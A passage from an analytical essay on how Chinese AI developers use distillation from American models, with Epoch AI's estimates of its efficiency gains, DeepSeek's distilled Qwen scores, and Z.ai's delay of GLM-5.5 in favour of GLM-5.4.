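Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, probably saves more. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times, which is roughly how much more compute the leaders have than their followers. The gains are smaller for smaller models. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on answers from R1, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9.

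A distilled model's scores can mislead a patron. Epoch AI warns that such models may do well on a particular set of tests and worse in general. Good scores also don't show whether the team could have achieved them without the stronger model, and its managers may not know either until they lose access. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources said it was late partly because American companies were getting better at defending against distillation, and that the new chip rule could delay it into 2027.

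On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. A private company can change its plans like this and let customers judge the result. Managers who had promised a ruler a model with three trillion parameters would find such a change much harder to propose.
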